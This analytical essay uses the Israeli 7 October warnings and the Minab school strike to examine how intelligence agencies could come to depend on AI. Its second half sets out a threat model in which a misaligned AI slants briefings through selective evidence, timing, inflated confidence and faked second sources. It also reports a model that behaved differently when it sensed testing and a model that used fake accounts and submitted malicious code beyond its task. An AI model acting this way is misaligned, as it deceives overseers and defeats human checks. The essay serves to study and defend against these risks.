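Israel had the opposite problem from the Soviet Union, since its officers played down signs of a real attack. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an assault on southern Israel in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. They crossed one of the most closely watched borders in the world. The barrier around Gaza, which Israel had completed less than two years earlier, combined a high fence and an underground wall with cameras, radar and remote-controlled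 machine guns.

Young conscripts, nearly all of them women, watched the camera feeds from bases near the fence. Each knew her stretch of the border well, including the farmers who usually worked there. The BBC's *They were Israel's 'eyes on the border'* (2024) describes how the observers saw men rehearsing raids and hostage-taking in the months before the attack, and reported it. Some of them told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in November 2023 that senior officers had not taken them seriously, and that they suspected this was partly because of their age and sex. On the day, attackers overran the base at Nahal Oz, killed more than a dozen observers and took seven hostage.

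An experienced analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. For more than a year, the army had held a copy of a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall. It described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. In July 2023 the analyst warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Bergman and Goldman, New York Times, 2023) quotes from the emails that followed. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario unrealistic. She replied, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary," and the colonel suggested waiting patiently.

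So Israel had separate evidence, skilled people and, in the analyst's case, three months, but the people who heard the warnings were unwilling to change their minds. The army's own inquiry, published in summary in February 2025, found that officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm. They had expected a ground raid from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. A week later, the domestic security service, Shin Bet, reported that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and had treated neither as a realistic threat. In November 2025, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's inquiries, concluded that the army had failed to raise the alarm despite exceptionally good intelligence.

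A small calculation shows how a reasonable person could dismiss each warning. Suppose a commander thinks the chance of an invasion in the coming months is 1 in 1,000. A warning that is ten times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if it isn't raises that chance to only about 1%, which is easy to dismiss. Three such warnings, if they are independent, raise it to about 50%, but an officer who goes back to 1 in 1,000 after dismissing each one will stay at about 1%. The captured plan, the analyst's comparison and the observers' reports were not fully independent, because they all concerned the same Hamas preparations, but together they still deserved far more weight than any of them got alone.

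These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. Hamas had trained near the fence for years without invading. On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active on phones in Gaza, but this had happened before without an attack. Senior officers discussed the signs in the early hours and decided that an exercise was the more likely explanation. If they had mobilised the army every time such signs appeared, they would have had many false alarms and would probably have given each one less attention.

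The sensors worked until Hamas attacked them. Cameras filmed the rehearsals, and interception units picked up the exercise. Confidence in the sensors did more harm than any fault in them. Both the army and Shin Bet relied too much on the barrier, and when drones and snipers disabled its cameras and guns on the morning of the attack, commanders lost much of their view of the border. The New York Times reported in October 2023 that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort. The unit had given up a simple source that might have helped in favor of a more impressive one.

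Some evidence suggests that enthusiasm for AI contributed to the failure. In the Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (Dwoskin, 2024), current and former officers blamed Unit 8200's emphasis on technology, which they said had made it harder for analysts to bring warnings to senior commanders. Others in the army disagree, and people who lost an internal argument have a reason to tell the story this way. No public evidence suggests that an AI system assessed the threat from Hamas and got it wrong. People concluded that Hamas was deterred, and that belief persisted despite contrary evidence that people had collected and correctly understood.

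### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The death toll is still disputed. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, down from his office's earlier count of 168. Iranian authorities had told the New York Times that at least 175 people died. Some reports list 182 dead, 168 of them children, but they may have misread the prosecutor's earlier count, which included adults.

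The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still listed the building as a military facility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises a preliminary finding, first reported by the New York Times in March, that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, prepared the strike coordinates from this outdated entry.

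At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. Nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the officers who chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. An automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office reported serious problems with it in 2020.

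Anyone with a web browser could also have found out that the building was a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing for the school and a website with dozens of photographs of pupils at work and play. Independent evidence was therefore plentiful and easy to find, and some of it had been public for years, but the people planning the strike did not look in the places where it was available.

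The software that officers used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian sites was badly out of date and needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published its own account.

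The US military probably had time to check the old entries. Nobody outside the military knows how many targets carried a warning, but suppose it was 300 of the roughly 1,000 that US forces struck on the first day. At 30 minutes each, 20 reviewers would need seven and a half hours. At five hours each, they would need just over six days of 12-hour shifts. By the Pentagon's own account, months of planning preceded the war. A school can't be moved during a review, as a missile launcher can, and the Americans and Israelis chose the day the war began.

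Later stages of review also failed to catch the error. Human reviewers would normally look at each planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could send anything odd to image-comparison software. It is unclear whether they requested that comparison at Minab, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

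### The people who might have caught it

The military had been losing staff whose job was to know where civilians were. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had mandated, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. A letter that the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026) published on 8 October instead gives a drop from more than 30 to seven, and a drop in comparable staff at Central Command from more than ten to one full-time person. Their work included mapping schools and other civilian sites. These staff cuts were separate from those at the intelligence agencies.

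Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a full team would have saved the school, though they thought it could at least have started inquiries sooner. Their caution is credible because they had good reason to claim more. Before 2025, when these teams had not yet been cut, the old entry had already gone uncorrected through several reviews. However, The Intercept reported in May that officials on the Joint Staff and at regional commands had told the Pentagon's inspector general that eliminating the programme's staff and funding also increased the risk to missions and American personnel.

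Targeting itself had declined for longer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before he became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it a moribund career field. He said it had withered over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Maven began that year, so AI cannot have caused the shortage. But AI may have made the shortage easier to tolerate, because software let a small staff produce many targets while fewer people had the skill to check a fixed site against fresh evidence.

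Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Would AI have prevented it?

Within days of the strike, critics blamed AI, partly because the US military was known to be using the language model Claude inside Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the campaign disagreed. They said analysts missed a change in the satellite images and either overlooked public information or did not enter it in the database. The compound was probably a "deliberate" target, from a list that people had built over decades, while the military mainly used AI for unknown or moving targets at the time. In this account, AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, because software can quickly compare many images and search the web.

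Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing the target database with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This looks like a good idea in the case of Minab, because a program that searched for the coordinates in 2025 would very likely have found a school.

But the proposal works only if someone acts on the result. The software in use already displayed warnings, and commanders proceeded despite them. A more specific alert might have worked better, because "there is a primary school listed at this address" is much harder to dismiss than a notice that the imagery is old, particularly if hundreds of other targets carry the same notice. An AI that worked only from the existing database would not have helped, because it would have had the same error. It might have repeated that error in a well-written summary that didn't mention the photograph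 was seven years old.

The critics' case has also become more precise since March. Klare notes that some commentators still attribute targeting errors in Iran to overreliance on AI in general, but nobody has published evidence of that for Minab. A better version of the argument blames tempo. Commanders wanted many targets at once and bypassed checks to get them, so an entry that had been wrong for about a decade led to a strike. Human Rights Watch argues that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and that the US military did not do so here. On this view, it hardly matters whether a person or a program put the school on the list.

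Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, neither of which involved a language model. In 2015 US forces hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians whom they had misidentified. The comparison equally supports the former officers' claim that people make such mistakes without AI and the critics' claim that the institution keeps failing to prevent them.

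Both readings accept that the entry was out of date and that someone had known this, but they differ on the remedy. More AI should help if the problem was mainly missing information. But if the problem was mainly commanders who would not wait, faster analysis could make the next case worse, since commanders would have more old entries to act on and the same few people to question them. The report of bypassed warnings favours the second explanation, though it rests on three anonymous sources. It came out four months after most of the former officers had given their explanations. Shanahan, who helped to build the AI programme, accepts part of both readings. He wants a better balance between people and machines, and also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

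### An investigation that few people could read

After a strike, a military normally assesses what it hit. The first two stages of the assessment of this strike were finished within a week and pointed to American responsibility. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They connected it with events a year earlier, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House were furious, and the agency's director lost his job.

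A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the strike plainly needed a full investigation by someone outside Central Command and that this investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The investigating officer submitted findings in April. The official said Central Command then kept them for further study because the failures went back years and involved many layers of the organisation.

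That could be true, and an honest inquiry into a decade of database errors would take time. But because of the secrecy, only a handful of officers had access to interviews with those involved in the strike, which contained lessons that could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. Other units may be working from database entries that are just as old.

In September, without the Pentagon's findings, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. This is consistent with the school having been hit because of an outdated target entry.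 The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

Trump has said that a mistake based on old intelligence "is possible", but also that he doubts there can be a conclusive report. He suggested, without evidence, that satellite images of missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". By mid-October the Pentagon had still not published its findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg had learned that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it at least until after the 3 November elections.

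## How could a misaligned AI exploit the dependence?

The officers and commanders in these past cases misjudged the enemy or trusted bad records without any software working against them. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its users did not intend and would reject, could exploit the same weaknesses on purpose. Nobody has published a case of this in an intelligence service, so researchers can only build a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about if certain conditions held. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares such work to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without arguing that any will happen.

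### How a cautious faction could become dependent

The faction's leaders in this scenario distrust their AI because they know its developers can't fully verify its aims. They accept its help anyway because they fear their rival more and believe the rival already has a similar system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect such pressure to grow, because a state that relies on people for its defence could fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Leaders will accept the AI's help only if they think refusing it is more dangerous than using it. They won't think so if the AI is no better than their own analysts, or if they have good reason to believe the rival is less hostile than they feared.

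For the first six months, analysts check every important report against their own satellite images and intercepts. The reports hold up, and some are better than the analysts' own work. The scenario requires that the AI's unwanted aims don't show in anything the analysts check. They might not show because the AI can tell which reports the analysts will check, or because it would gain nothing by distorting minor ones. If the analysts caught a single deliberate distortion in these months, the leaders would probably stop using the system.

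Then the rival moves missile units towards the border. A proper check takes a day, but the leaders want an answer by evening, so they postpone it and rely on the AI's reports. This can happen only if the deadline is shorter than the check and nobody with authority insists on waiting. Leaders could break the chain here by taking only reversible steps, such as dispersing their aircraft, until someone has checked the warning.

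The crisis passes, and the AI turns out to have been right about the missile units, so skipping the checks seems to have saved effort. Some of the analysts who did those checks have moved to other desks or left, and their managers don't replace them because the AI covers the work. This stage requires the next crisis to arrive before the agency rebuilds its staff, which could take years. A long quiet period would help the agency recover, as would an embarrassing mistake by the AI while enough skilled analysts remained to recognise it.

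The AI's misalignment matters only in the last stage, when it misleads leaders on a question where its aims conflict with theirs. It might make the rival look ready to attack so that the leaders give the AI control of more weapons. The AI would need to have such an aim and be able to pursue it over many reports without anyone noticing, and the leaders would have to act on those reports. A contradictory report from an ally could still stop them, as could a leader who refused to start a war on the word of one source.

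Haste, budget cuts and the AI's real usefulness could cause the earlier stages even if the AI did nothing to encourage them. A misaligned AI could speed them up by recommending that the agency move idle reviewers to busier desks, but an honest system might give the same advice for good reasons.

If each of these five stages had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario would have a probability of about 3%. With an 80% chance at each stage, it would be about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the overall probability depends on the conditions. A frightening rival would make several stages more likely at once, because leaders would be more willing to accept the AI, skip the checks and act on a warning.

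### What a good record can prove

Suppose analysts check 500 of the AI's reports, using methods that would catch any distortion, and find none. A misaligned AI that distorted 1% of its reports at random would have less than a 1% chance of producing 500 clean ones. A leader who initially saw a 5% chance that the AI was misaligned in this way could lower that estimate to less than 0.04%.

Suppose a faction's leader thinks there is a 5% chance that its AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would distort only a report that could decide whether the faction goes to war, it would produce 500 undistorted routine reports as reliably as a well-aligned one. Because that record is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), the leader's estimate should stay at 5%.

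Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed. It expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, but acknowledges in the report's limitations that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

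Researchers disagree about whether the greater danger comes from AIs that rarely misbehave or from AIs with persistent unintended goals. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current AIs reasonably balance what their developers and users want in the vast majority of cases, but still thinks misbehaviour in the remaining few could carry a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. Checking routine reports is weak protection against either kind, because rare failures may not appear in those reports and an AI with constant hidden goals would have a reason to pass the checks.

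An AI that behaved well only when checked would need to recognise a check, and there is evidence that current models sometimes can. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is the paper's main complaint. Audits are also artificial, and an agency that checked real reports weeks later would give the AI fewer clues that it was being checked.

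### Distortion without a false sentence

An AI could mislead leaders without making any errors for analysts to find. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from 2026, suggests that AIs may often persuade by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest.

An invented example shows how much selecting evidence can distort a judgment. Analysts have 20 observations of a rival's army. Ten are twice as likely if an attack is coming as they would be otherwise, and the other ten are half as likely. They cancel out, so if the chance of an attack was 10% beforehand, it is still 10%. A two-page briefing has room for eight observations, and the AI includes six alarming ones and two reassuring ones. A leader who takes the briefing as a fair summary will multiply the odds by 16 and put the chance of an attack at 64%.

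Every sentence in the briefing is true, and an analyst who checked every cited document would confirm that. But the briefing is skewed towards alarm because of the 12 observations the AI left out. An analyst would have to go back to the full set to discover this, and even then the skew would prove little about the AI's aims. If the AI had picked eight observations at random, the briefing would have been at least this skewed towards alarm about one time in 12.

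The AI could also mislead through emphasis, by including all 20 observations but putting the alarming ones on the first page and the rest in an annex. A president with ten minutes to read may never reach the annex, although a later inquiry would find that the information was there.

An AI that manages a queue of incoming material can also influence a decision through timing. Suppose a photograph of missile crews standing down arrives at 9 a.m., and leaders meet at noon. If the AI doesn't analyze the photograph until 3 p.m., its report will be accurate but too late for the meeting. The AI could also recommend taking another satellite image just after the satellite has passed, which would leave the leaders waiting hours for the next pass.

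Stated confidence is the hardest of these to check. "We cannot rule out an attack within 48 hours" is true in almost any tense week, but it sounds like a warning. If the AI puts the chance of an attack at 40% when the evidence supports 10%, one quiet week can't prove it wrong, because even at 40% an attack is less likely than not.

A misaligned AI could also use the same methods to make leaders miss an attack, by presenting the reassuring observations first or raising no alert.

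A misaligned AI could be behind the second source a leader consults to check its claims. In the essay's example, an AI tries to convince a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A chief of staff, a think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails all seem to support the claim, but all trace back in some way to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest arguments available. An intelligence service could be misled in the same way if it shared the AI's finding with an ally whose next report repeated it.

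### Why a dangerous rival is no reason to believe the AI

Leaders who depend on an AI can easily argue for depending on it more. They might say that the rival is becoming more dangerous, so they no longer have time for slow human checks. This argument is circular if they learned about the growing danger from the AI, because their reason to trust the AI more is a warning they believe because they already trust it.

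An agency could build this circle into its rules by accident if, to save time in an emergency, it suspended human checks whenever the estimated chance of war rose above 30%. Suppose its own sources put the chance at 10%. An AI report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the estimate to 31%. One moderately alarming report from the AI would therefore end human checks on all its later reports, which could push the estimate higher still.

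The argument isn't always circular. Radar data that the AI doesn't process may show missiles in the air, or an ally with its own agents may report that the rival is mobilising. The danger is then well established, and waiting may lead to deaths. But a real danger is not evidence that the AI is accurate. It makes a correct warning more valuable and a false one more harmful, and the greater harm from a false warning is a reason to check more.

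A rough estimate made without the AI's help would be enough to reveal the circularity. Even if a few human analysts could say only that the chance of war was between 5% and 25%, leaders would notice when the AI's figure reached 70%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines what could happen without such an estimate. In one of its two endings, the US government uses a misaligned AI throughout the military and as an adviser to policymakers. The AI uses the race with China as a pretext to gain a larger role. People who oppose it lose credibility, and the government eventually becomes too dependent on it to shut it down.

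The story shows how the steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that leaders would behave this way. It also makes the AI superhumanly persuasive, though an AI that is a faction's only source of information about its enemy might not need to be. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* draws on tabletop exercises by the scenario's creators and argues that most participants underestimate how persuasive such an AI would be. The participants themselves decide how persuasive the AI is, so the exercises don't measure how persuasive a real one would be.

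### Losing influence to honest systems

A faction could lose its independent judgment even if its AI never misled anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people's interests partly because they need people to run them. Officials can question an instruction, and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI takes over their work, this check on the state weakens, even if no AI seeks power. Politicians still make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI what to decide, and the work becomes too complex for people to review without more AI. Employers who expect a skill to become unnecessary stop training people in it, which makes automation more likely.

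As in the misalignment scenario, the faction in this argument adopts the AI because it fears a rival, then lets its own skills decline. But the AI never deceives the faction, so catching dishonest AIs would not solve the problem. If two rivals with honest systems raced each other into dropping their checks, a mistake about the enemy could go uncorrected on either side.

The argument covers whole economies and cultures as well as states, and it rests on incentives and historical comparisons. For example, governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Under this argument, those who resist handing over power are likely to lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for companies that compete on cost, but less so for intelligence analysis. A few dozen analysts with their own evidence cost very little compared with an army,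 so a faction could keep them without falling behind.

The two dangers can also combine. An agency might rightly come to trust an honest AI over several years and lay off its analysts. If that trust carried over to the next model, a misaligned successor could skip the early stages of the scenario.

### What evaluators have found in current models

The best public evidence about misalignment comes from AI developers and the organisations that test their models, and none of it concerns intelligence work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August 2026.

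METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

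The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A faction deciding how far to trust such a model should care more about the reviewers' reason for their rating than about the rating itself. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the rating becomes less reassuring with every improvement to the model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

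In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 seriously misbehaved in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

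The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

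The model's answers to direct questions were often right, but they did not predict what it did while working on the task. An officer who questions an AI about its own warning could face the same problem. The AI might explain sensibly how to present evidence fairly and then write a slanted briefing, so the officer would need to examine the briefing itself.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its models' misconduct in cybersecurity tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This misconduct doesn't show that the models had long-term plans of their own, but an AI could distort intelligence without one. If an agency rewarded an AI for warnings that leaders acted on, the system could learn to make its warnings more alarming than the evidence justified, without aiming to start a war.

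The institute had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. That makes the result less representative of ordinary use, but a government can also easily set an impossible task, for instance by demanding certainty about what an enemy leader will do next week.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse in a real crisis than in tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for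 measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Good benchmark scores may mean only that training taught the models to do well on benchmarks.

Many of these problems were discovered only afterward. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that several such incidents had failed in the same way: nobody was monitoring the tests. A wartime agency with fewer specialists would probably find it harder to notice misconduct, particularly an omission such as a missing paragraph.

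### Would anyone find out in time?

Events expose many false warnings. If an AI predicts an invasion on Tuesday and nothing happens, its users learn something, but how much depends on what they did in the meantime.

| How leaders respond to a false warning | What they see next | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No attack | The warning was probably wrong |
| Quietly strengthen their defences | No attack | Either it was wrong or the defences deterred the rival |
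| Mobilise openly | The rival mobilises too | It seems right, but their own move may have alarmed the rival |
| Strike first | War | They can't observe what the rival would otherwise have done |

A first strike is the most dangerous response to a warning of attack, and it may never show whether the warning was correct. Inspectors can sometimes check claims about physical objects after a war. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors searched for the stockpiles of banned weapons that intelligence agencies had reported and found none. It is much harder to establish that a rival would not have attacked the following week, because after a first strike the rival fights back whatever it had intended. Captured war plans might not settle the matter either, since armies make many plans that they never use.

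An AI that exaggerates the risk of war can take a long time to discredit if it gives probabilities, even when leaders ignore its warnings. If it puts the chance of war at 40% each week and the true chance is 10%, each week without war favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5. It would take six such weeks for the evidence to favour the lower figure by more than 10 to 1. By then the odds of war might be very different, and the leaders might already have acted on the second warning.

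A rival AI system might catch the distortion sooner, especially if a different company had trained it and it used different sources, which is a good reason to have one. But the second AI must see the evidence the first one left out and be willing to report the problem. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that AIs with different goals would collude, though this is speculative. If the two systems openly disagree, leaders might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake, or side with the system that has the better record, which in this scenario could be the misaligned one. The disagreement shows that at least one AI is wrong, but leaders need someone who can read the raw evidence to find out which.

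Suspicion of the AI could protect a faction from this kind of exploitation, depending on how its leaders respond. American cadets and Israeli soldiers were wary of AI advice in experiments, and leaders who fear their AI have a strong motive to keep testing it. If they pay for separate evidence and people who can use it, they will probably prevent the exploitation. Merely discounting the AI's briefings helps much less. Suppose a leader halves the weight of the slanted briefing, from 16 to 8. The leader's estimated chance of an attack is still 47%, compared with the 10% that the full evidence supports. An AI that expected this discount could include seven alarming observations and one reassuring one, which would raise the estimate to 78% even after the leader halved the weight.

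Careful checks also slow a faction down, but unless missiles are already in flight, the faction could limit them to the few warnings that might lead to war.

Current models may be unable to exploit this dependence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that the recent incidents became widely known while AI agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They see these incidents mainly as security failures and think spending on controlling AI agents is likely to do more good than spending on alignment. Their view fits METR's finding that limited capability is the main reason for reassurance. Any model that summarises reports has to leave out most of the evidence, but it would be much harder to use those omissions to pursue a hidden aim across thousands of reports without any checked report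 revealing it. No public evidence shows that a current model can do this.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that AI's unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now, and worries more about institutions rebuilding human work around AI. That unreliability is a good reason not to expect the full scenario soon, but it does not make the dependence safe. An intelligence agency could rebuild its analysts' work around today's models. It might then need a decade to train enough analysts to work without them, while developers release more capable models every few months.

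## What signs show that a faction can no longer judge threats without AI?

A faction has lost its independent judgment if its people could not assess a threat in time for a decision with every AI system switched off. Few governments would switch off their AI during a war to find out, and an outage would reveal the problem too late to train anyone. They need earlier signs, and tests they can run while the AI still works. The closest public example of such a test came in 2026, when the Pentagon had to replace its main AI model during a war.

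### The attempt to replace Claude

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading AI model on the US military's classified networks. In January, after US forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a threat to the military's access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael's fear that the software might go down or refuse to work in "the next fight like this one".

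The two sides then fell out over Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military up to six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that set a 180-day limit, which would have expired in early September.

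The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude to fight it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude, and others expected the dispute to end. Air Force Times (2026) also reported that some people had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

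People familiar with the dispute estimated that the replacement would take three months to a year or more, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), and one contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An Air Force laboratory's memo to its contractors, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), suggests that by July the department-wide deadline was about the end of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

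If Michael's figures are right, most of the replacement took a little over six months. No independent count is public, and Michael had reason to make the change look easy. He told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Users' preferences and Grok's speed don't show whether the new models assess an enemy as accurately as Claude did.

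The Pentagon also added suppliers, clearing eight companies for its classified networks on 1 May: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Officials wanted to prevent "vendor lock", according to Defense One's *7 AI firms cleared to provide tools for classified Pentagon networks* (2026). But Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so the eight suppliers do not amount to eight separate models. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) adds that some contracts were unfinished and that the Pentagon gave no date for the models' availability. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department did not correspondingly expand its capacity to evaluate models.

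### Dependence on one supplier and dependence on AI

It seems the US military could do without Anthropic, given half a year. But the episode did not test whether it could do without AI, because Claude kept running until another model took its place. The analysts who went back to Excel came closest to working without AI, but only on some tasks, and nobody has published how well they did.

Dependence on AI is different from dependence on one AI company, and a faction can have either without the other. An agency with eight models is safe from a contract dispute, but if nobody there can read a raw satellite image, it depends on AI completely. Another agency might use a single company's model for everything and still have analysts who write an assessment without it every week. Losing that company would slow the agency down, but it could still tell its government whether an attack was coming.

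Extra AI suppliers protect against an outage, a model that falls behind its competitors, or a developer who deliberately "poisons" a model, which was another of Michael's fears. They can also hide a loss of human skill. If work moves to another model whenever one fails, no outage stops assessment, and the agency may never notice that its analysts couldn't have continued without AI.

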